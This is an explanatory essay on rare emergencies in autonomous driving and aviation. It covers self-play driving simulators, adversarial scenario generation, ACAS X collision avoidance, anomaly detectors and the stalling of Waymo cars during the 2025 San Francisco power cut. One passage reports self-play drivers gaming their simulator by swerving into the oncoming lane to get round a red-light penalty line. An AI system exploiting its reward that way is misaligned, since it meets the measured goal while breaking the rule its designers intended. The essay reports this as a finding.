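Realistic scenes can still cover too few kinds of event. An attacker that learns one reliable way to cause a crash may keep repeating it, so that the driver learns to avoid only that. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tried to prevent this by choosing attacks partly at random and by teaching the attacker from pairs of paths that differed substantially. The attacker was also rewarded for anything that lowered the driver's score, so it found ways to make the driver stall or leave its route as well as crash. The driver's good results against other methods' attacks suggest that this worked. But all those attacks were movements of road users in scenes from one collection of recordings, so they could not include other kinds of emergency, such as a flood.

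Using a world model to generate a long list of hazards may also leave gaps. DoNews argues that situations covered in training can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs on real roads to cause new failures.

Variety can also disappear when developers train a generator on the output of an earlier one, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose they train a generator on the engineer's million flights, which include five emergencies, and it reproduces every frequency exactly. They then train a second generator on a million flights from the first, and continue in the same way. The expected number of emergencies in each round equals the number in the round before, but the actual number varies by chance. If it reaches zero, no later generator will produce an emergency, because its training data will contain none.

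If the number of examples in each round follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that the emergency has disappeared is 0.7% after one round, about 21% after five and 42% after ten. An event with 3,000 examples would almost certainly remain in the data. The emergency would disappear much sooner if the output were cleaned after each round. For example, if a filter for unrealistic flights removed half of the generated emergencies each time, the expected number would fall from 5 to about 0.16 after five rounds.

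This calculation assumes that each generator learns only from the one before it. If the engineer puts the original million flights back into the training data for each new generator, the five real emergencies can't disappear, though generated routine flights may increasingly outnumber them. She can also ask the generator for emergencies directly. *OpenLongTail* avoids the problem because its generator learns from real recordings and only the driving model learns from the output. ADV-0's attacker learns from paths it generated itself, but the method limits its drift by comparing it throughout with a fixed copy of the original traffic model.

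## Whether practice in simulation can replace recorded experience

Most of the generated scenarios in the driving studies began with a recording of real traffic. A learner can also produce its own experience by acting in a simulator and observing the results. This is most attractive when an event is too rare to record. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at one per 100 million flight hours. At that rate, someone who flew continuously would go more than 11,000 years on average before a collision, so there will never be many real examples to learn from.

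### A driver trained on copies of itself

The largest test of this idea is Gigaflow, the simulator in which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driver without any human driving data. Training repeats the following loop:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps, which it also stretches, skews and flips. Each gets a destination, a size and a set of preferences.
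2. One small neural network, with six million parameters, controls them all. For each road user it receives the nearby road and the positions and speeds of others, but not their destinations or preferences.
3. The simulator moves everyone and gives out rewards and penalties. Road users gain by reaching their destinations and lose by crashing, running red lights or braking too hard. The preferences set how much each of these counts, so some drivers are cautious, others run lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.
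4. A second network predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The difference between this prediction and what an action actually earns is called the advantage.
5. The software makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Every road user then gets the updated network, so the traffic improves along with the learner.

As the drivers improved, most of their experience became routine, as it does for real cars. The researchers therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, those whose advantage was close to zero. An engineer can filter recordings the same way only if she can measure which moments matter. In the simulation, the second network's predictions provide that measure, because a moment that went much better or worse than predicted is one the driver has not yet mastered.

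A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. It cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total.

The finished driver beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests, two of which start from recorded traffic that it had never trained on. On one of these, nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers judged nine unavoidable, and attributed another four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it and the remaining two to other road users who ignored traffic lights. On the other, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers blamed it for five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into it or because the scenario began with a collision already under way.

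It also handled some unusual situations that nobody had scripted for training, such as a crash blocking all but one lane of a motorway. The hardest of these skills appeared only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres.

The developers made those judgements about blame themselves. In the third test, CARLA, a fifth of the driver's infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues consider this a flaw in the test, because the driver would need training for that particular scenario to avoid them. They may be right, but a person running into the road is also a standard example of a rare emergency. It would help to know how often a skilled human driver would have hit the same simulated pedestrians.

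Gigaflow's most striking figure, 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, is weak evidence of how it would handle emergencies. In that test, all the other road users were copies of the same driver, set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances. *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, points out that in Gigaflow all three move according to the same simplified vehicle model. A Gigaflow pedestrian therefore can't step sideways off a kerb.

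### More practice or more kinds of practice

Gigaflow combined an enormous amount of practice with many driving styles, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered. Cornelisse and colleagues held the amount of practice fixed and varied the number of starting scenes. They trained each driver by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Each scene took its road layout, starting positions and destinations from a nine-second Waymo recording, but the drivers never saw how people had driven in it.

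The researchers then tested the drivers on the 200 held-out scenes in which the car's path crossed the most other paths. The other vehicles either followed a simple rule for keeping a safe gap or repeated what people had done in the recording. The table gives the share of runs in which the driver caused a collision.

| Scenes in training | Rule-based traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|
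| 10 | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 4.9% |

A driver trained on 10 scenes practised each one about 5,000 times as often as a driver trained on 50,000, but did far worse. This is good evidence that repetition can't make up for a lack of variety. The gains from adding scenes level off after 10,000, and the slight worsening at 50,000 could be chance. Road layout and starting traffic changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped.

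More practice against the same opponents can also fail to help. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained drivers for up to 100 billion steps and tested them along the way. The drivers hardly ever caused a collision with copies of themselves, but they caused about ten times as many in traffic that followed the simple gap-keeping rule. Collisions in that traffic did not fall steadily with training. Adding rewards for comfort and staying in lane increased the difference between the two settings.

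This seems to contradict Gigaflow, whose driver kept learning new skills for more than a billion kilometres. The most likely explanation is that the driver continually met both reckless and timid road users and could not tell in advance which was which. Distelzweig and colleagues credit this variety with narrowing the gap, although they did not test this by removing the varied styles from Gigaflow.

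On 1,000 difficult scenes, a driver trained by self-play in simulation scored higher than a model trained to copy recorded human driving, in all eight kinds of traffic. When the other cars followed the gap-keeping rule, the self-play driver scored 46.7 out of 100 and the copying model scored 27.7. When the other cars replayed real human driving, the scores were 38.8 and 37.7. The advantage of practice over copying was therefore clear in simulated traffic but very small in the traffic most like real driving. However, replayed cars don't react, which puts any driver that departs from the recording at a disadvantage.

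The learner's own behaviour can also lack variety. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a driver that had practised for 100 billion steps. Most of the driver's remaining failures were timeouts, in which it waited for a gap in the traffic and never took one. Further self-play mostly reproduced these timeouts.

The method returns to a saved moment before the failure, when the driver's prospects still looked good, and tries again in five styles from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful retry only if the retry doesn't cause another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner. It then repeats the retry with different random events to check that the success wasn't luck, and trains the driver to act that way in its normal style. After 1 billion more steps, the driver did better in every kind of traffic tested. Making the driver more aggressive or continuing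 ordinary self-play did not achieve the same balance of safety and progress.

This matters for emergencies because the decisive mistake often comes well before the crash. A car that enters a bend too fast on ice may have no good action left by the time it slides, however often the system has practised sliding, so the practice has to begin before the bend.

### What half an hour of human driving adds

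To keep self-play from settling on habits alien to people, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a model to copy 30 minutes of driving, made up of 200 nine-second recordings by the expert drivers of Waymo's cars. They then ran self-play as before, but with an added penalty for departing from the copying model:

total loss = self-play loss + *λ* × (difference from the copying model)

The difference is between the probabilities the two models give each action in situations the self-play driver gets into. The number *λ*, here 0.075, sets how much this difference counts.

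In replayed human traffic, the copying model reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. Yet using it to guide the self-play driver reduced the share of scenes in which that driver caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%, measured over 10,000 ordinary scenes with replayed traffic. A model that learned by copying alone caused a collision in 1.6% of scenes, even after training on the full Waymo dataset, about 2,500 times as much human driving.

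Collisions were also milder for the driver trained with human data. Of its 62 collisions, 2.0% changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% of the pure self-play driver's 213. This implies about one severe collision, down from about 50. The difference is probably partly because pure self-play taught drivers to hurry. Rewards were worth slightly less the longer they took to earn, so these drivers finished in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for drivers with a human guide.

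However, the overall success rate stayed at about 97% when the 30 minutes of human data were added, because the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Increasing the human data to three or thirty hours made little further difference to collisions.

The benefit was smaller in the 200 difficult scenes. After training on 50,000 scenes, the share of runs with an at-fault collision fell from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, and from 3.8% to 2.8% in rule-based traffic. From the human data, the driver learned ordinary habits, such as keeping a greater distance and waiting for others to pass, which leave more room when something goes wrong. It almost certainly did not learn how to handle an emergency, because half an hour of expert driving is very unlikely to contain one.

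### Rules that were missing from the simulator

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* shows how hard it can be to reproduce Gigaflow's results. Researchers at the University of Tartu trained two drivers on a map of their city with 436 kilometres of lanes. On three sets of routes in CARLA, their drivers scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow's. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, which also had the advantage of training on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

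The researchers gave the Tartu drivers no reward for halting at a stop sign because their map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. They watched 117 of the resulting violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to wait for, and in another 24% it did give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a danger. A human driver stops at an apparently empty junction because someone may be hidden from view. These drivers trained with perfect knowledge of nearby traffic, so stopping had no such benefit.

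To test whether the network responded to give-way lines, the researchers set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, with the network controlling both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of the meetings. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one meeting. The network had learned its own way of deciding which car went first, which worked as long as both cars used it, but a human driver with priority would expect to go first.

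The drivers also exploited a gap in the simulator, which represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized cars for touching it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and went round the line. Most of the others came from a technical difference in how the training simulator and CARLA define running a light.

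More practice would probably not have fixed any of this, since none of it cost the drivers anything in training.

### Computing when to warn a pilot

Large aircraft carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks possible, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The older version, TCAS, follows a large collection of hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer worked out in advance. It does not learn by trial and error as the self-play drivers do, but it also gets its behaviour from a model of what could happen and not from recorded collisions. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how:

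1. Engineers divide the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, according to the positions and velocities of the aircraft.
2. A statistical model gives the probability of each state that could come next, for every piece of advice the system could give.
3. The engineers set a very high cost for a near collision and a low cost for an alert. Reversing or strengthening earlier advice also costs something.
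4. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, where it knows the cost of every state, and works backwards. For each earlier state and piece of advice, it averages the costs of the states that could follow, then adds the cost of giving the advice. It stores the cheapest option.
5. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the advice.

This method, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible path without listing each one. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

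An example with invented numbers shows how the penalties balance false alerts against collisions. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 10 for an alert. Another aircraft is approaching, with a 10% chance of being on a collision course. The system can alert now, when nine alerts in ten would be unnecessary, or wait ten seconds and alert only if necessary.

If the pilot responds promptly, an alert now leaves a 0.01% chance of a near collision. With a penalty of 10 for an alert and 10,000 for a near collision, the expected penalty of alerting now is 10 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 11. If the system waits and then needs to alert, the chance is 0.5%, and the expected penalty of that alert is 10 + 0.005 × 10,000 = 60. A later alert is needed only one time in ten, so the expected penalty of waiting is 0.1 × 60 = 6, and the system should wait.

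Now suppose one pilot in ten responds ten seconds late. A late response to an early alert works as well as a prompt response to a late alert. If the alert is also late, the response comes too late to help, and the chance of a near collision is 20%.

| | Alert now | Wait ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every pilot responds promptly | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10% × (10 + 50) = 6 |
| One pilot in ten is late | 10 + 1.4 = 11.4 | 10% × (10 + 245) = 25.5 |

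The best choice is now to alert at once, although only the assumption about pilots has changed. If the designers had left slow pilots out of the model, the computer would have found the best choice only for pilots who respond quickly, and running it for longer would not have helped.

In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that earlier collision avoidance logic assumed pilots always respond in the same way, and that flying can become less safe when they don't. They built variable responses into the model instead.

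Hand-written rules can contain the same mistake. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. The system instructed one to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had recognised that this pilot was descending and reversed its advice to the other aircraft. Its designers had not anticipated the full range of pilot behaviour.

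### Searching for the near collisions that remain

Engineers test systems like these on simulated encounters. In the simulations that Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe, an encounter model built from radar recordings generates the aircraft's movements, and other models represent the sensors and the avoidance system. The recordings contain few collisions, if any, but they show how aircraft ordinarily turn, climb and descend, and the simulator can combine those movements into dangerous encounters.

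*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports a comparison of TCAS and a version of ACAS X in about six million simulated encounters. TCAS allowed 2.18 near collisions per 10,000 encounters and ACAS X allowed 1.74, about a fifth fewer. A near collision meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate set of about 293,000 encounters, ACAS X also gave roughly half as many alerts, so its designers had not reduced near collisions simply by adding warnings. In September 2018, a standards body accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

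To improve the system further, its designers needed to know what the remaining near collisions looked like. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that controls the random events in a simulated encounter, such as a pilot's decision to turn. The program receives a large reward for causing a near collision, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft miss each other. It is also penalised for unlikely events, so it favours the most likely routes to a near collision, much as the attacker in ADV-0 has to stay close to normal traffic.

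The program searched 100 encounters with an earlier prototype and found near collisions in 18. This is not an accident rate, because the program was steering each encounter towards a collision. Finding none in the other 82 did not prove they were safe.

Several of the 18 depended on timing. In one, the system instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed from below towards the other aircraft, and the system's attempt to reverse its advice came too late. In others, an aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot moved in the wrong direction before obeying. Lee and colleagues consider these very unlikely in practice and passed their findings to the developers.

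Their simulator left out sensor noise, and every simulated pilot obeyed in full after a fixed delay. The search could therefore produce a pilot who flew the wrong way for a few seconds, but not one who kept descending on a controller's orders, as happened at Überlingen.

### What a simulator has to get right

Realism in general seems to matter less than expected. Gigaflow's world has no weather or camera images, and it uses parked cars to represent every kind of obstacle, yet its driver did well in recorded traffic. But this driver and the other self-play drivers received positions and speeds directly, so their success doesn't show that training in simulation teaches a system to recognise a strange object.

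Varying a simulator's settings during training can sometimes make up for its inaccuracy. The Tartu researchers could not make their simulated cars respond to the controls exactly as cars do in CARLA, and their drivers at first made no meaningful progress there. They then made each training car respond up to 10% more or less strongly than normal to steering and acceleration, without giving the network the amount. Training on this range of cars proved crucial to driving in CARLA at all. The engineer could similarly vary an aircraft's weight, its engine response and the pilot's delay, instead of seeking one correct value for each.

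However, this works only for things that someone has thought to vary. If an engine failure in her simulator always begins with a warning light, her system may learn to wait for the light, however many times she varies the weight and the weather. If every simulated pilot obeys, varying how long they take does not prepare the system for one who refuses. It may well be more useful to model the decisive feature, even crudely, than to model everything else accurately.

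Most of these examples still use recorded experience, but for a different purpose. ACAS X needed recordings of ordinary flight but hardly any of collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues used recordings to set up the starting scenes, and half an hour of them to teach courteous driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes adapting a driving system to a new city through self-play on the city's map, without recordings of people driving there. Gigaflow needed no recordings, but its developers had to specify by hand what counts as good driving.

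Clean records of normal operation may therefore be more useful for building a simulator than for training a system directly. A million routine flights can show how aircraft, pilots and controllers usually behave, and the simulator can then introduce a failure. It will be least reliable where behaviour changes in an emergency, because routine flights can't show how an aircraft handles with a damaged wing or how long a frightened crew takes to react.

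This suggests that the engineer would do better to test her simulator against her five real emergencies than to add them to a million routine flights. She could start the simulator from the first seconds of each emergency, give it the actions the crew took, and check whether the simulated aircraft does what the real one did. If it doesn't, she has found something missing from the simulator before using it to train her system.

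## Whether a system can notice the unfamiliar and stop safely

The engineer's million routine flights can train a detector that learns only what normal flying looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, which is a more direct use of them than building a simulator. It needs no examples of emergencies, and removing abnormal flights from its training data should make it more sensitive to them. The best argument for clean domain data is that a system may not need to have seen an emergency before if it can notice one that nobody has recorded and then stop or call a human.

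### Learning what normal looks like

Researchers call this anomaly detection. One common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The engineer could build one as follows:

1. She cuts her recordings into one-minute pieces. If each piece contains the ground speed, descent rate and pitch once a second, it has 180 numbers.
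2. The first half of the network turns the 180 numbers into eight, and the second half turns the eight back into 180.
3. Training adjusts both halves so that the rebuilt numbers come as close as possible to the originals, on average over the routine flights.
4. She runs the finished network on routine flights that it was not trained on, and sets a threshold that only 1% of the errors exceed.
5. In flight, the system calculates the same error every minute and raises an alarm if it is above the threshold.

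The error is usually the average squared difference between each original number *x* and its rebuilt version *x̂*, after scaling the measurements so that none of them dominates:

*E* = [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*₁₈₀ − *x̂*₁₈₀)²] ÷ 180

Eight numbers can't describe every possible set of 180, so the network has to rely on regularities in routine flight. For example, an aircraft approaching a runway at the usual three-degree angle descends at about 5 feet per minute for every knot of speed. A network that has learned this can store the speed alone and work out the descent rate, which at 140 knots is about 700 feet per minute. If the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute instead, the network can't reproduce both numbers, and the error is large. Aircraft often descend that fast at higher altitudes, so a filter that checked each value separately might not flag the 1,500.

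The method can still miss emergencies. A network with too much capacity learns to copy whatever it receives, so it will reconstruct an engine failure as accurately as a routine flight. An emergency may also start from readings that look normal. If a detector had checked the inputs to the weather model that failed without warning, it would have found only moderate storms until they grew stronger than those in the training data. Dietterich concedes that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty, and that includes autoencoders.

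A detector that flags anything unfamiliar will also raise false alarms, because most unfamiliar things are harmless. Helicopters are not emergencies, but the MITRE detector at Las Vegas flagged many of them because its training data had left them out. The more harmless oddities an engineer removes before training, the more of them the detector will report as anomalies.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

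False alarms are a bigger problem than they sound, because emergencies are so rare. Suppose that an emergency occurs once in 100,000 flights, and that a detector catches 99% of emergencies but also raises an alarm on 1% of routine flights. In ten million flights, the results would be:

| | Emergencies | Routine flights |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 99,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are real, or about one in a thousand. In general, if *p* is the chance of an emergency, *d* the share of emergencies that the detector catches and *f* the share of routine flights that set it off, the chance that an alarm is real is

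*pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Improving *d* hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every emergency would be wrong in 999 alarms out of 1,000. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. The engineer could lower the rate by raising the threshold, but the detector would miss more emergencies.

She could also require two detectors to agree. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 98% of emergencies and raise a false alarm on 0.01% of routine flights, so about one alarm in 11 would be real. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because detectors trained on airliners would all tend to flag a helicopter.

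Whether a thousand false alarms for every real emergency are too many depends on how the alarms are used. If analysts review them after the flight at ten minutes each, finding one real emergency takes about 170 hours of work, which an airline might accept. Pilots who heard that many false warnings would soon ignore them.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its driverless cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February. At the rates in the example, counting each ride as one case, that would mean about four emergencies a week and 4,000 false alarms, or one false alarm every two and a half minutes. A real car checks its surroundings many times a second, so its false alarm rate per check has to be far lower than 1%. False alarms can be fairly frequent if they only make the car slow down a little, but they must be rarer if they make it stop in a traffic lane.

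### An alarm is not a response

A large error shows only that something is unfamiliar. An engine fire calls for a landing, a broken speed sensor should be ignored, and a helicopter requires no response, but all three might produce the same error. The engineer can check which measurements the network rebuilt worst, which may narrow down the cause. But a detector trained on normal flights contains no information about how to respond to anything else.

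The response therefore has to come from a fallback the designers prepared in advance or from a human at the time. Driverless cars use both. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. Thousands of them now do this on public roads, so the arrangement has been tested in practice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer.

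Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that traffic lights started to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo logged 1,593 stops there that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) put the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more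 than once.

Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So most of the time the cars noticed that the signal was dark and responded correctly.

The failures were still serious. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told a March hearing that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

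### Why the queue grew

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can change. Suppose 600 cars are in the dark area, each drives for three minutes before it needs another confirmation, and each confirmation takes an assistant 30 seconds. Fifty assistants can answer 100 requests a minute, but the 600 cars would send about 170 if none had to wait for a free assistant. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when each car gets one answer every six minutes (600 ÷ 100). Each car then drives for three of those minutes and stands at a junction for the other three, so about 300 cars are blocking junctions at any moment. With only 200 cars in the area, there would be hardly any queue.

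The earlier formula for the risk of leaving the operating domain treated the chance of harm from the fallback as a fixed number. In a power cut, that chance rises with the number of other cars using the fallback at the same time. A company could find the fallback safe in a thousand tests on one car and still not detect this increase.

Koopman told Fortune that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems largely right, since Waymo ran its normal service for almost an hour after the requests surged. But the cars' software generated the requests, and Waymo has since changed it.

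Soon after the event, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested several other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo might have prioritized requests poorly. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last of these best but does not rule out the others. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because advice to the cars behind is no use until the car at the front of the jam moves.

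Smith also objects to calling a stop in a live traffic lane a safe fallback. Under the usual classification of automated driving, a car is at level 4 if it can reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith argues that this condition should meet a minimum standard. A car that pauses in traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where a human must be ready to take over.

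More recordings of dark traffic lights would probably not have prevented the jam, since Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts before. This time, many cars requested help at once, which no recording from a single car can show. That problem was foreseeable. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies.

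Waymo has made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as without power. Cars in that region then "don't even need to reach out" about a dark light, a Waymo director told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

In the example above, either halving the number of requests or doubling the number of assistants would remove most of the queue. Cutting requests is cheaper, but Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and a car that no longer asks for confirmation will get no correction if it misjudges a junction. The change also won't help in the next event that makes many cars ask for help, such as an earthquake, unless someone has already given the fleet instructions for it.

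### What a remote assistant can do

Waymo's assistants answer specific questions, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo stresses that they do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A separate team based in the United States handles crashes and talks to the emergency services.

The office of US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. The main finding of its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, is that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can judge how much of a car's good record is due to the software, or how many cars would stall if the assistants were busy.

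Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The senator's office also worries about their slower connection, which typically has a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. That extra tenth of a second could matter a great deal in remote driving, but it matters much less when an assistant is advising a stationary car. On the night of the power cut, it was trivial compared with the time spent waiting for an answer.

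Bad advice from remote assistants is a more serious worry. The companies all said that their software would ignore dangerous instructions. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The assistant was supposed to help when the software needed it, and the software was supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes, but both safeguards failed in this case.

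For this reason, Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that evaluations should treat the car and its assistant as one system. A company can improve that system by making either part better, but can also make it worse without changing the software, for instance by adding cars faster than it adds assistants.

### The regulator's letter

At the power cut, most cars recognised that something was wrong and stopped. Other failures suggest that cars do not always get that far.

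On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless cars. The agency had found a "clear pattern" over several months of such cars interfering with police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

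Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", the term safety engineers use when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Morrison also rejected rarity as an excuse, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

A fleet can encounter emergencies regularly even if each car rarely does. A single car might go months without coming across a burning building, but Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week. If each car came across an emergency scene once every 10,000 miles (an invented rate), the fleet would encounter over 400 a week. That is often enough for a company to collect examples and test its cars on them, though such scenes would still be a tiny share of its recordings.

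The letter gives no number of incidents and no rate per mile, so it can't show whether driverless cars block ambulances more often than human drivers do. It also does not mention training data or identify any other technical cause. A lack of examples is one plausible explanation, especially for a car that fails to recognise a flare, but there are several others:

- Smoke or flashing lights may interfere with the sensors.
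- The software may detect the flares correctly but give more weight to staying on its route.
- The car may recognise the danger and stop, but in a place where it blocks the fire engine.
- It may ask for help and get a slow or incorrect answer.
- The company may not have received or passed on a warning to avoid the area.
- The designers may never have specified what the car should do when a police officer's signals contradict the traffic lights.

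The incidents probably have different explanations. Wang reports that at the March hearing, a deputy fire chief described a Waymo car encroaching on a fire scene inside an area that cars were supposed to avoid. Better recognition of fire engines might have kept it out, but so might a working system for passing on the warning. Software is a clearer explanation for the problem behind Waymo's November recall, in which cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

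Recordings from each car could show, in many of these cases, whether the software failed to recognize the hazard or recognized it and responded wrongly. If the log shows that the software identified a flare two seconds before driving past it, training on thousands more pictures of flares is unlikely to help. NHTSA has asked the companies for solutions, and it would learn more if it also asked for the logs.

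### What California and Texas now require

California's new rules mostly do not depend on what a car can recognise. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April, that let local officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area. They must also answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds.

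This is a new form of the Bound view, in which officials shrink the operating domain during an emergency. A car doesn't have to recognise smoke if officials have already closed the street to it. But an official has to send the message, which the first fire crew to arrive may not have time to do, and the company has to receive it. A supervisor at the March hearing contrasted the required 30 seconds with the roughly 50 minutes the city had spent on hold.

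Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Another law, GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), addresses the queue directly, but only from July 2028. Companies will have to maintain enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they expect to need at once, and enough staff to respond immediately. If many cars fail together, the company must notify local authorities and send technicians to any cars it can't recover remotely. A court can fine it up to $10,000 for each car still obstructing an emergency operation more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

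An earlier draft required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, or 1,000 people for a fleet of 3,000. Waymo had about 70 on duty. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio had nothing to do with how often cars need help. That was a fair criticism, and the legislature dropped the ratio. But under the final law, each company works out the worst case it must staff for, and a company that had never imagined a citywide power cut would have planned for too few requests. The law also excuses delays caused by a wider failure of the phone network, though stranded cars may do the most harm during a disaster that takes down the network.

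The final law requires people who drive cars remotely to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California. These requirements do not apply to assistants who only give advice, so Waymo's assistants abroad could apparently continue.

Texas relies more on promises that companies make in advance. Since 28 May, companies have needed a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. To get one, they must certify that their vehicles obey traffic laws and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and that the state police agency has their plan for dealing with emergency services (TxDMV, 2026). The state has also opened a public complaint process. The promise to stop safely after a system failure is useful, but it doesn't cover a car that stops in front of an ambulance while its system is working.

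There may eventually be a national standard for how driverless cars should behave around emergency crews. A California congressman introduced a bill on the subject in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### How a fleet can crash less and still block ambulances

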